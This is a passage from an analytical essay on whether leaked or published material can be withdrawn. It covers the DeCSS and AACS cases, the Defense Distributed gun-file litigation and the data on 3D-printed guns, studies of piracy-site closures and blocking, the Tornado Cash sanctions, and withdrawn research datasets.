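Elfving, the trial judge, reasoned much as Kaplan did. If posting a trade secret on the internet ended its legal protection, he wrote, thieves would have every reason to post what they stole as quickly and widely as they could. Bunner appealed. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that the injunction did not violate Bunner's right to free speech, assuming there was still a secret to protect, and sent the case back for a lower court to check whether there was.

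Justice Moreno agreed about the constitutional test but thought the check unnecessary. He observed that nobody would call the method secret if a defendant had learned it from a computer magazine, and he saw no reason to treat information on numerous websites differently. By February 2003, DeCSS was available at hundreds of places online, and universities were teaching the flaws of CSS in computer science courses.

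The California Court of Appeal reached the same result in February 2004 and reversed the injunction. The DVD CCA had already tried to drop the case, but the judges thought the question important enough to decide. They found no evidence of when Bunner first posted the program, and therefore no evidence that CSS was still secret at the time. By the time the DVD CCA sued, the people most interested in the information could already get it. An order against disclosure would serve no purpose if there was "no secret left to protect".

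The judges accepted that a trade secret may survive being posted online if the posting is obscure or disappears quickly, because the people who could profit from the secret never see it. They also stressed that they were ruling on a preliminary order and a limited record, and that a full trial might have produced better evidence.

Both courts quoted an earlier case in which a judge was troubled that any internet user could destroy valuable rights by posting something online. Kaplan took this as a reason to act. The Californian judges shared the concern but ruled the other way, mainly because the two laws protect different things. The copyright statute prohibits offering a tool, so the five-hundredth person to offer it breaks the law just as the first did. Trade-secret law protects secrecy, which ends when enough people know the information, so a person who repeats it afterwards reveals nothing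 new.

The evidence also differed. Kaplan held a full trial, and Corley openly intended to go on helping people find the program. Bunner had apparently taken it down soon after the suit began, and the DVD CCA could not show that his copy had caused any additional harm. Even with better evidence, wide publication would have seriously weakened the California claim, whereas in New York it mattered only to whether an order was worth making. An owner who relies on secrecy therefore has to act within days of a leak, before the information becomes generally known. Neither court ordered the destruction of copies strangers already held. In terms of the five meanings of withdrawal, Kaplan's order made offering the program unlawful and removed one public copy.

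### DVD sales after DeCSS

Kaplan thought the spread of DeCSS threatened "to injure or destroy" the studios' ability to sell films on DVD. Widescreen Review (2010) published figures from the industry's trade group on what Americans spent in the following years on buying and renting films.

| Year | DVD ($ billion) | All home entertainment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.1 | 13.9 |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
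| 2002 | 8.6 | 19.0 |
| 2004 | 16.7 | 21.8 |
| 2006 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| 2009 | 16.4 | 20.0 |

Older reports give higher totals because the trade group lowered its past estimates in 2010. It cut its total spending estimate for 2008 from $22.4 billion to $21.0 billion, according to Fritz (2010).

Spending on DVDs rose about eighteenfold in the seven years after DeCSS appeared. Much of the increase came from people replacing videotapes, but total spending on home video also grew by more than half. DeCSS did not destroy the market, though it may still have cost the studios money, since nobody knows how much people would have spent without it. The decline after 2006 isn't good evidence of harm either, because Blu-ray and digital sales were growing, a recession began at the end of 2007, and by then people could download films that someone else had already unlocked.

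The law may also have helped in a way the New York case doesn't show. A company that sells copying software in shops is easy to sue because it has an address and a bank account. In 2004 a federal court in California ordered one such company, 321 Studios, to stop selling its DVD-copying programs, and it closed the same year. Free programs that did the same job stayed online. The law thus kept DVD-copying software out of ordinary shops, much as export controls had kept strong encryption out of ordinary browsers, though nobody has measured how many sales this saved.

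### Changing the lock

Kaplan compared publishing DeCSS to a newspaper printing the combination to a bank vault. Even if nobody opens the vault, the bank has to reset the lock. He noted that replacing the DVD encryption system would be far harder, because a new system might make existing players obsolete. More than five million American households already owned a player, and the studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD.

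Each manufacturer had its own master key for CSS, so the DVD CCA could have made future discs unreadable with the key DeCSS had exposed. But CSS used 40-bit keys, the same length that the export rules had favoured, and its design had further flaws. Frank Stevenson, a programmer, soon published an analysis that made withdrawing one key pointless, because it let an ordinary computer work out a disc's key in well under a minute without any manufacturer's key.

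A format that had not yet reached the public was easier to change. In December 1999, according to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*, the electronics company Pioneer said it would launch the DVD-Audio music format without CSS and add encryption later by updating the players' software.

The industry planned for leaks when it designed the successors to DVD, HD DVD and Blu-ray, which went on sale in 2006. Their encryption, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), gives each player its own set of device keys. An approved player uses these keys and a block of data on the disc to calculate the key for the film. If someone extracts and publishes a player's keys, the licensing body can change the block on future discs so that those keys no longer work but other players' keys still do. The designers arranged the players as the leaves of a tree, so that one entry in the block could serve a whole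 branch. Shutting out $r$ players takes at most $2r - 1$ entries, even if there are billions of players.

The system faced its first serious test within a year, when a member of an online forum published a "processing key" in February 2007. This key, an intermediate number in this calculation, worked at the time for every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on sale. In April the licensing body announced that it was withdrawing the keys of the affected software players, whose users would need an update to watch new films. It also sent takedown demands to websites that displayed the number.

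The number was only 32 characters long, so suppressing it was even less practical than suppressing DeCSS. On 1 May the news site Digg began deleting posts that contained it. Users responded by posting it so often that it filled the front page, and the site gave in that evening. People put it on T-shirts and set it to music. (How often attempts at suppression attract attention in this way is a question for the studies of takedowns.)

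The key change worked as designed, and the famous number could not open the discs with the new block that came out in late May. But hackers had a replacement at around the same time, and the licensing body had to prepare another change. Each change made new films harder to copy for a while, which could help the studios because a film earns much of its money soon after release. It did not protect the discs already in people's homes, which the old number still opens.

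A leaked item can be revoked when it has to work with something that the party trying to revoke it will release later. The studios were in that position because they kept releasing films. They also had to be able to update honest customers' players, which is easy for software on a computer but much harder for a standalone player, and to change the keys faster than hackers could find the new ones. Satellite broadcasters were better placed because they could change a key every few seconds, while the studios' changes had to wait for new discs to reach the shops. The publisher of a program like PGP cannot revoke it this way, because the program needs nothing further from its publisher to work.

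## The Defense Distributed gun files

In May 2013 the US State Department told a small Texas group, Defense Distributed, to take the design of a plastic pistol off the internet. As with PGP, people could use the design without further help from its publisher. But it couldn't hurt anyone until somebody made the gun with a 3D printer, a machine that builds solid objects in thin layers from a digital model. Because of that extra step, the file could spread without the guns, and the two spread quite differently.

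### The Liberator and the letter

Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, had co-founded the group to publish gun designs that anyone could use without asking the authorities. "The technology will break gun control," he said at the time, as quoted in *Printing Violence* (2025) by Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws. The pistol, which he called the Liberator, fired one shot at a time and broke after a few, so Everytown considers it "more of a theoretical threat than a practical one".

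The group posted the file in early May, and by its own count people downloaded it more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department sent its letter on 8 May. The department relied on the export controls that had once covered PGP, since the Munitions List includes technical data about weapons as well as weapons. As in the PGP case, the government treated posting a file on an open website as an export that needed a licence. The department told the group to remove the Liberator and several other files from public access until the group had asked for a ruling and received approval.

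Wilson complied at once, and the group announced that its website had "gone dark", as Memmott recorded in *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark*. But Wilson promised only to clear his own servers and said that removing all the data from public access "might be an impossible standard", Motherboard reported. Many people had downloaded the file through Mega, a New Zealand hosting company, and The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, also had copies. "I mean, we win," Wilson told Popular Science that day. ABA Journal's *State Dept. tells Texas law student to take down Web blueprints* cited the Washington Post's judgement that the foreign postings had put the matter beyond US authorities' control.

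Motherboard agreed that the files were permanently available, but reported no sign that people were printing the guns. Memmott put the price of a suitable printer at $8,000.

### Why a court kept the files offline

The State Department took nearly two years to rule on the files, although its regulations let applicants ask for faster treatment after 45 days. According to Lawfare, it decided that six of the original files and several new ones fell under the export rules. In 2015 Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, sued. They argued that the licensing rule was a prior restraint, a rule that stops publication in advance, and asked for permission to post files during the case.

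In September 2016, a federal appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to let the group post the files while the case continued. Writing for the majority in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Judge Davis (2016) compared the two mistakes the court could make, without deciding whether the rule was constitutional. If the court wrongly kept the files offline, the group would regain its rights at the final judgment. But if it wrongly allowed posting, the files "would remain online essentially forever" on foreign sites, and the government would gain nothing by winning later.

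Davis's evidence was the Liberator, which people could still get from The Pirate Bay three years after the takedown. The group drew the opposite conclusion, because forbidding it to post something already available seemed absurd. Davis replied that the group also wanted to post files it had never released, so most of the possible harm had not happened yet. His argument is stronger than Judge Kaplan's comparison with the burning pasture in the DeCSS case, because nobody outside the group had copied the new files. But it gives much less reason to keep the Liberator itself off the group's website.

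Judge Edith Jones dissented. She wrote that in nearly forty years of munitions export controls, the State Department had never tried to enforce them against someone for posting files on the internet. (The investigation of Philip Zimmermann had ended without charges.) She pointed out that courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as an irreparable injury, and that the group had been unable to publish for more than three years. She also thought the danger was overstated, since the internet was full of information about lethal devices and the world was "awash with small arms". Davis answered that the ability to make untraceable guns with almost no skill was not yet widespread.

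Davis's comparison of the two mistakes would apply to almost any popular file, harmful or not, because copies outlast a court case. It shows that a wrong decision to publish is permanent, but it doesn't measure how much damage publication would do. Davis largely deferred to the government on that question. The loss he called temporary also lasted a long time, because the case went on for two more years and ended without a final ruling on free speech.

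### The settlement and the states

Defense Distributed took the case to the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) opposed a hearing and cited rules that the State and Commerce Departments were preparing. Those rules would move most ordinary firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, as the Clinton administration had done with encryption. The Court declined the case in January 2018. That June the government changed its position and settled, agreeing to let the group publish its files and to pay part of the group's legal costs.

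The group put its files back online on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued the federal government in Seattle, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik suspended the permission to post them. When he extended his order in August, he rejected the argument that the files were already available. He reasoned that posting them on the group's own well-known site could still do harm, even if a skilled searcher might find a copy in some remote part of the internet. Kaplan had made the same argument about casual visitors, and Lasnik had no more data to support it than Kaplan had.

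In November 2019 Lasnik ruled that the government had given the permission unlawfully. The two departments issued final rules in January 2020, and Lasnik blocked the part that covered gun files. An appeals court lifted that order in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Control of the files therefore moved to the Commerce Department, but this did not free them as the rules of 2000 had freed encryption, because anyone posting a ready-to-print gun file for the whole world to download still needs a licence.

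These export rules did not stop Americans from giving the files to one another. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, recounts that between August and November 2018 the group ran its website as a shop and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In 2020 it resumed online transfers, but now screened each visitor first.

### Sharing, holding and making

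In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter. That November the state made it a crime to distribute printable gun code to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. A separate clause of the law makes it a crime for unlicensed people to print a gun. The group now refuses to supply the files through its website to people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence or to anyone outside the United States.

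The group challenged the New Jersey law, and courts in Texas and New Jersey spent years disputing which should hear the case. Krause's court upheld the dismissal of the case in February 2026. Krause wrote that some code counts as speech, but "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" does not. In its complaint, the group had treated many kinds of file together, from printer instructions to plain text about gun laws, without explaining what each expressed. The trial judge had invited it to add detail, but it had declined.

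The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* rightly calls the Third Circuit's ruling narrower than one that all gun files lack protection. The ruling is still harder on publishers than the DeCSS appeal, where the judges accepted from the start that the program could be speech. Krause requires a publisher to show first that the code expresses something. Knapp's *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026) reports that the appeals court refused a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court ordered New Jersey to respond in September, Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026) reports. New Jersey's restrictions remain in force.

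New York went further in May 2026. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) describes a law that bans selling or distributing the files. The law also bans possession by unlicensed people who intend to make guns or certain illegal parts. Prosecutors have to prove that intent, so a New Yorker who keeps the Liberator file out of curiosity apparently commits no crime.

Separate rules cover making guns. Davis noted that federal law let people make an untraceable gun for their own use, as long as they did not transfer it to anyone. Many states are stricter. Eleven generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, according to Everytown figures cited in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). Most other countries strictly regulate the guns, but the legal status of the files is often unclear. A court in England has convicted a man of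 possessing the files.

### What Wilson had won by then

Wilson was right about the copies. The State Department's letter achieved only the first of the five meanings of withdrawal, an end to official distribution, and that lasted only until the group returned. *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) catalogued gun designs on ordinary websites over more than two years and recorded the Liberator and its variants more than 70 times, in more than ten separate accounts and folders. American officials had not removed the public copies, and they never tried to make private holders delete theirs. Laws against sharing or holding the files came years later and apply only in some places.

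He overlooked the work his group had not yet released. Davis found that the group had posted no new files online in the three years after the letter. Officials who cannot recall a published file can still deter the same publisher from releasing another, provided they can identify and find the publisher and the publisher fears prison. This did not stop the technology, because other designers, many of them anonymous, kept publishing. But the legal pressure did change how the group operates. When Schaufelbühl and colleagues visited its website, it blocked foreign visitors, charged for access and required a US social security number. Most of the other sites they examined offered files for free.

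Wilson also wanted to break gun control, and the download count is very weak evidence of whether he succeeded. Somebody who downloads a notorious file may be a hobbyist, a journalist or a person who wants to annoy the government. Only later evidence could show whether the release put guns in the hands of people who could not otherwise get them.

### Printed guns recovered by police

For several years there was hardly any such evidence. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) found 186 cases worldwide involving printed guns or gun parts up to August 2023, based on a search of news stories, police announcements and social media. The earliest was the arrest of a man in Japan in mid-2014, a year after the Liberator came out. The best American figures come from Everytown, which collected police data from 20 cities, according to WYSU's *Thousands of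 guns are found at crime scenes* (2025).

| Year | Cases found worldwide | Printed guns recovered in 20 US cities | Of which New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2019 | Fewer than 10 a year | No figure | No figure |
| 2020 | Fewer than 10 | 32 | No figure |
| 2021 and 2022 | Mid to high double digits each year | No figure | No figure |
| 2023 | Mid to high double digits by August | No figure | 33 |
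| 2024 | No figure | 325 | 123 |

The worldwide count is clearly far too low. It contains fewer than ten cases for 2020, when 20 American cities alone recovered 32 guns. One case can involve several guns, but more likely, most recoveries never make the news. The researchers began collecting in February 2021, so they may also have found recent stories more easily than old ones. They note that police started publishing more about printed guns around the same time. The jump in 2021 is therefore probably real but less abrupt than it looks.

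Recoveries of printed guns in Everytown's figures grew about tenfold in four years, or roughly 79% a year on average. That is slightly slower than the "doubling or tripling" an Everytown official described in The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), but New York's number nearly quadrupled in a single year. The figures follow the same cities throughout, so the rise cannot come from more cities starting to count, although officers may have become better at recognising printed guns.

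These numbers are still small compared with the nearly 350,000 guns used in crimes in Everytown's wider data set, which covers more than 50 cities over the same five years. Lieb cites a federal report that police submitted nearly 27,500 privately made guns for tracing in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. The 2023 figure is about 5% of the 515,121 crime guns that ATF, the federal firearms agency, counted in trace requests that year. The report has no separate count of printed guns. Most privately made guns used to come from kits of nearly finished parts, and CBS News reports that 19,000 untraceable guns, mostly built from such kits, were recovered in 2021.

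A more useful measure of harm is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A printable design adds little where factory-made guns are easy to buy or steal, so the same file can pose a much greater risk in some states than in others. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, told NPR that printed guns had mattered less in places where other guns were easy to get and were spreading fastest where gun laws were strongest.

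Most of the 186 cases were seizures, and only eight involved someone firing a gun. But Lieb reports that, according to police, the killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 probably used a 3D-printed gun. *Printing Terror*, a study of far-right extremists, observes that the feared hijackings and assassinations of leading politicians with printed guns had not happened in the decade after the Liberator. It also found that extremists were showing more interest in the technology as it improved.

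Printed guns can be as hard to recover as the files. Schaufelbühl and colleagues describe American buybacks, where people can hand in weapons without punishment, sometimes for a reward. One man boasted online that he had turned in a batch of printed guns and parts for $21,000 in gift cards, after spending about $50 on materials. The organisers changed their rules. Buybacks rely on each item handed in leaving one fewer in circulation, which is no longer true when the owner can print replacements for less than the reward.

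### How newer designs replaced the Liberator

Most of the guns behind the rise were not Liberators. Of the 2,133 entries in the 2023 survey of designs, only 270 were for guns made almost entirely of printed parts, like the Liberator. Another 322 combined printed parts with other materials that made the gun more dependable. The largest group, 1,544 entries, was printed frames that the maker completes with factory-made gun parts. Many entries repeated the same model or changed only its decoration, but after grouping these the researchers still counted about 1,000 distinct designs.

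Publication sped up in 2019 and again in 2021 and 2022. By then, members of a loose online community were testing one another's designs before release, correcting faults and writing instructions for beginners. Their best-known design, the FGC-9, came out in 2020, and fighters in Myanmar's civil war reportedly used it against the military government. When YouTube and Reddit tightened their rules, members moved to other sites. Printers had also become much cheaper and easier to use. Everytown reported in 2025 that reliable printers started at about $250.

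Walther (2014) argued in *Printing Insecurity?* that existing arms controls were adequate for printed guns but that governments should keep watching the technology. This was a sound judgement for the Liberator. Someone who measured the harm in 2015 or even 2019 would have found very little, and could easily have concluded that the release was harmless. By the time printed guns worked well enough to attract criminals, the files, the community and the habit of sharing had been spreading for years, and no one could withdraw them.

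It is harder to say how much of this came from the original file. The 2023 survey credits the Liberator with prompting many new designs, and about a dozen variants descend directly from it. But most later designs imitate factory-made guns, so their designers did not need the Liberator file. It probably helped them by showing that a gun could be printed and by attracting a great deal of publicity. Wilson pointed out in 2013 that files for machining metal gun parts were already on hobby websites. As printers became cheaper, someone else would probably have published a printable gun within a few years.

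Stricter rules on gun kits may also have contributed to the recent increase. Everytown says the rules reduced the supply of kits and led more people to print their own parts. If so, part of the increase comes from people switching from one kind of untraceable gun to another, and the recovery figures overstate how many more criminals are armed because of the files.

### Laws aimed at the printers

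Because the files could not be recalled, legislators turned to regulating 3D printers. New York's 2026 law and a similar one in California would require new printers to detect gun designs and block them from being printed. Lieb explains that the software would compare each job with a library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. This would be withdrawal in the fifth meaning, since people would keep their copies but could no longer make anything from them. The film industry did something similar when it used new discs to block leaked player keys.

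Lawmakers regulating printers face a harder task than the disc designers did, because a film pirate needed each new disc, whereas someone who wants to print a gun can keep using an old printer. Lieb cites an industry estimate of more than three million 3D printers worldwide, up from 30,000 in 2012. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in October that California exempts printers people already own. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) in June, would have made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns.

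Designers could also alter a gun part until the software no longer recognises it. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work". A stricter filter would catch more disguised parts but would also block more harmless objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles an illegal trigger part. The software could still have some benefit. A teenager who buys a new printer and downloads a well-known file might well give up when the printer blocks it, even if a committed gun-maker would not.

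No printer has to block anything yet. New York's requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if its expert panel finds that the technology isn't ready. California is waiting for ASTM International, a private technical standards body, to publish a standard for blocking software. The state's justice department would then have two years to adopt its own requirements, according to Everytown's *Leading the Way*, and manufacturers would get more time after that. If ASTM hasn't published a standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking for one, according to GovBuddy's bill summary, *AB 2047*, and the requirement may never take effect.

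## Measured effects of takedowns, blocking and sanctions

PGP, DeCSS and the Liberator are famous partly because attempts to suppress them failed publicly. Files that disappear after one letter from a lawyer rarely become famous, so a collection of famous cases probably makes suppression look weaker than it is. Lists of mirrors don't correct for this, since they show that copies existed but give little indication of how many people used them. Some researchers have measured use directly, before and after an intervention, for pirated films, a program that hides the origin of money, and withdrawn research data.

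### Closing one large site

Megaupload was a website where people stored files and shared links to them, and most of what they shared was pirated. At its height it accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice seized its servers, and within days about 25 million gigabytes of files were inaccessible.

Comparing film sales before and after that date would be misleading, because sales always fall after Christmas. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, instead compared 12 countries where the site had been popular to different degrees. In December 2011, 16.9% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its streaming sister site, against 1.8% in the United States. If the closure made people pay for films, sales should have risen most where the site had been most popular. Three Hollywood studios supplied weekly figures for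 digital purchases and rentals. In simplified form, the model was:

$$\ln(\text{sales}_{jt}) = \beta\,(M_j \times A_t) + c_j + w_t + \text{error}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of internet users in country $j$ who had visited Megaupload, and $A_t$ is 1 in weeks after the closure and 0 before it. The term $c_j$ accounts for lasting differences between countries, and $w_t$ accounts for anything that affected all of them in the same week. Danaher and Smith estimate $\beta$ at about 2.5 to 3.3 for purchases, after allowing for each country's own sales trend. So a country's purchases rose by roughly 3% more after the closure for each additional percentage point of its internet users who had visited the site.

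Across the 12 countries, the studios' digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been. The same calculation showed no increase the following winter, when no comparable site had closed, so a seasonal pattern probably does not explain the result.

Most of Megaupload's users didn't start buying films from these studios, though. The estimate is 53,500 to 66,400 extra purchases and rentals a week in countries where the two sites had drawn about 24 million visitors in a month, or roughly one extra transaction a month for every hundred visitors. The true figure must be somewhat higher, because the data leave out other studios and DVDs, but nobody knows how many of the other visitors found another pirate site and how many watched fewer films. Spain, France, Belgium and Mexico account for much of the pattern. The estimate also includes the effect of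 similar sites tightening their rules in response to the closure.

### Blocking one site and blocking many

Seizing servers requires the cooperation of the country they are in. British courts took the easier route of ordering the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block their customers' access to certain sites. The sites stayed online, and customers could still reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, or switch to a pirate site that wasn't on the list.

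The courts ordered the blocks in three waves. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares the waves using data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. Because the blocks applied to nearly everyone, there was no unaffected group, so the study compares people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

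| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | 19 | 53 |
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Up for sites of the same type | Down for some types only | Down |
| Visits to VPN sites | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

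People who lost access only to The Pirate Bay moved to other sites. Its heaviest users' visits fell from an average of 231 a month to 12 after the block, while their visits to similar sites rose from 80 to 103. Danaher and colleagues review two other studies with similar results. Dutch providers blocked The Pirate Bay without any lasting fall in piracy, and after the German authorities closed Kino.to, a popular page of links to pirated films, new link pages replaced it.

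When the courts blocked 19 or 53 sites at once, some people began to pay. Danaher and colleagues attribute this to the effort of finding a new site, learning to use it and deciding whether it is safe. In 2013 visits fell only at sites that store whole films, which users often reach through the link pages that the courts had blocked. Visits to sites for swapping files directly between users did not fall. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that the larger blocks had frightened people, because frightened people would presumably have avoided both kinds of site.

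Some of the difference between the effects of blocking one site and blocking many may be due to timing. Netflix had launched in Britain only four months before the 2012 block, so people who lost access to The Pirate Bay then had fewer legal services to turn to than people affected by the blocks in 2013 or 2014.

The gains were also small in absolute terms. After the 2014 block, affected users averaged about 2.4 visits a month to paid streaming sites, and the block accounted for about 0.2 of a visit. Each wave's data end after three months, so people may have found new pirate sites later. The overall fall in piracy is even harder to determine. A 2016 summary by Smith, one of the team, in *Website Blocking Revisited* gave a 22% fall among affected users after the 2014 block. The journal article makes no claim about the size of the fall, because heavy users had already begun visiting other pirate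 sites less.

The film industry's trade association gives money to the research centre behind these studies. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*). The 2012 result gives some reason to believe him, because it did not help the industry.

Removing individual files can work too. Danaher and colleagues cite a study in which sales of protected titles rose by 15% after a company got pirated e-book copies removed from websites and search results. Under the five meanings of withdrawal, all these measures only removed public copies or made them harder to reach.

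### Sanctions on a program nobody could change

Tornado Cash is a harder case, because no one could take down the program. It is stored on Ethereum, which can run programs automatically when someone sends them money. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can look up every payment on it, but Tornado Cash hides who paid whom. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and receives a password, which she later uses to withdraw the same sum to a new address. If hers is the only deposit, the link is obvious, but if there are a thousand, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing which was hers.

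In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up their ability to alter or remove its pools. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it.

Use of the program fell at once and stayed low. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counted blockchain transactions from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, and transactions overall fell by 72%. The program worked as before, but its main website had gone offline and some cryptocurrency exchanges refused transfers connected with it, so using it took more skill and carried more legal risk.

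The study has no proper comparison group because all the pools it compares were under sanctions. A slump in cryptocurrency trading that year may explain part of the lower average, but it is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

Brownworth and colleagues also found that the three pools for smaller sums held more money on average after the sanctions than before, which they take as a sign that the program remained viable. This is weak evidence of use, because some of that money may belong to Americans who could no longer lawfully withdraw it. The 100-ether pool held less than before, and the researchers suggest that it may no longer have had enough users to provide anonymity.

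If they are right, the sanctions also made Tornado Cash less useful to people who ignored them, because its users are harder to trace when more people use it. Few files depend on other users in this way. DeCSS, for example, unscrambles a disc equally well no matter how many people use it.

Block production gave the authorities another possible chokepoint. An Ethereum transaction takes effect only once it is in a block, the next batch of entries in the record, and 12 specialist firms known as builders assembled about 79% of the blocks in the sample. Many of them kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year. After a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped. By the end of that year, Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of blocks, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through the major builders.

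This delayed users very little. If only one builder is willing to include a transaction, and it builds 10.6% of blocks, the user waits an average of $1/0.106$, or about nine blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the refusal of nearly 90% of the industry delays the transaction by less than two minutes. Brownworth and colleagues still call the system fragile, because it had come to depend so heavily on one firm. But anyone may become a builder, and the researchers concluded that the people who kept including Tornado Cash transactions did so on principle, since blocks with those transactions earned lower fees than others. It therefore seems likely that another builder would replace Titan if it stopped including them.

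### The appeal ruling and the end of the sanctions

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of six Tornado Cash users who had sued the Treasury. The sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. More than 1,100 volunteers had taken part in the procedure that removed all control over the pools. This made the program impossible to recall, but it also meant that nobody could keep others out of the pools, so the statute did not cover the program.

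Willett added that the North Koreans the Treasury was targeting were "not actually blocked from retrieving their assets" despite the sanctions. He suggested that Congress could update the 1977 law. His ruling did not protect people who use such a program for crime, and it did not cover the parts of Tornado Cash that its developers could still change.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025. Any later growth in its use is hard to attribute to that decision alone, because use was already recovering under the sanctions. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) reported this recovery three months before the appeal ruling. Brownworth and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2023, so they can't show whether the delisting increased use. The developers remained in legal danger. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm,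 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges.

### Research data that outlived its withdrawal

Unlike film pirates and money launderers, who expect opposition, most university researchers want to follow the rules. One might therefore expect them to stop using data that its creators have withdrawn.

For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan read nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people, which researchers used to train and test recognition software. After criticism over privacy, the creators of two of the collections withdrew them in 2019. These were MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face photographs from Microsoft, and DukeMTMC, video of people walking across Duke University's campus in 2014. More than 2,000 of those people will remain in every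 downloaded copy of DukeMTMC, as The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) pointed out.

Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each collection. In those published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the sample is representative, there were roughly 270 and 365 uses in total that year. Both estimates are probably too low because the researchers could not find every modified version of the data.

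Much of the datasets' persistence came from modified versions. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still on two public archives. The researchers found no public copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two collections made from it were still available with the original images, and most later users worked with modified versions like these. They also found 20 public code repositories offering software already trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Anyone who downloads this software benefits from the photographs without having copies of them, so deleting every photograph would not have ended this use.

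The study can't show how many researchers the withdrawals stopped, because it has no estimate of how many would otherwise have used the data. The withdrawals were also weak. Microsoft said only that it had removed the collection "because the research challenge is over", and one of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not through official channels, so many users may not have known that anyone objected. Peng and colleagues recommend that conferences and journals check submissions for withdrawn data. This would give them real leverage, since academics need to publish and usually name their data when they do.

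Such checks may still come late. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a collection of images of patients' faces that the data-sharing site Kaggle took down. The journal *Scientific Reports* retracted papers based on it, but other researchers kept using it.

### When suppression attracts attention

Attempts to suppress something can make more people want it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer whose online survey of the California coast included her house. Before the suit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Over the next month, more than 400,000 people visited the site. The writer Mike Masnick later named this the Streisand effect. Another famous example came in 2007, when users filled Digg's front page with a leaked disc key.

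These examples have the same bias as the famous files. Better evidence comes from China, where researchers could observe what large numbers of people did. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) studied the government's overnight block of Instagram in 2014. Millions of people got VPNs to keep using it. Many then also joined Twitter and Facebook and read political pages that the government had blocked for years, although they had shown little interest in politics before.

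Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found almost the opposite when they gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around censorship. The students began looking for sensitive political news only after the researchers had encouraged them for a while. They were used to doing without such news, whereas the Instagram users had lost something they opened every day.

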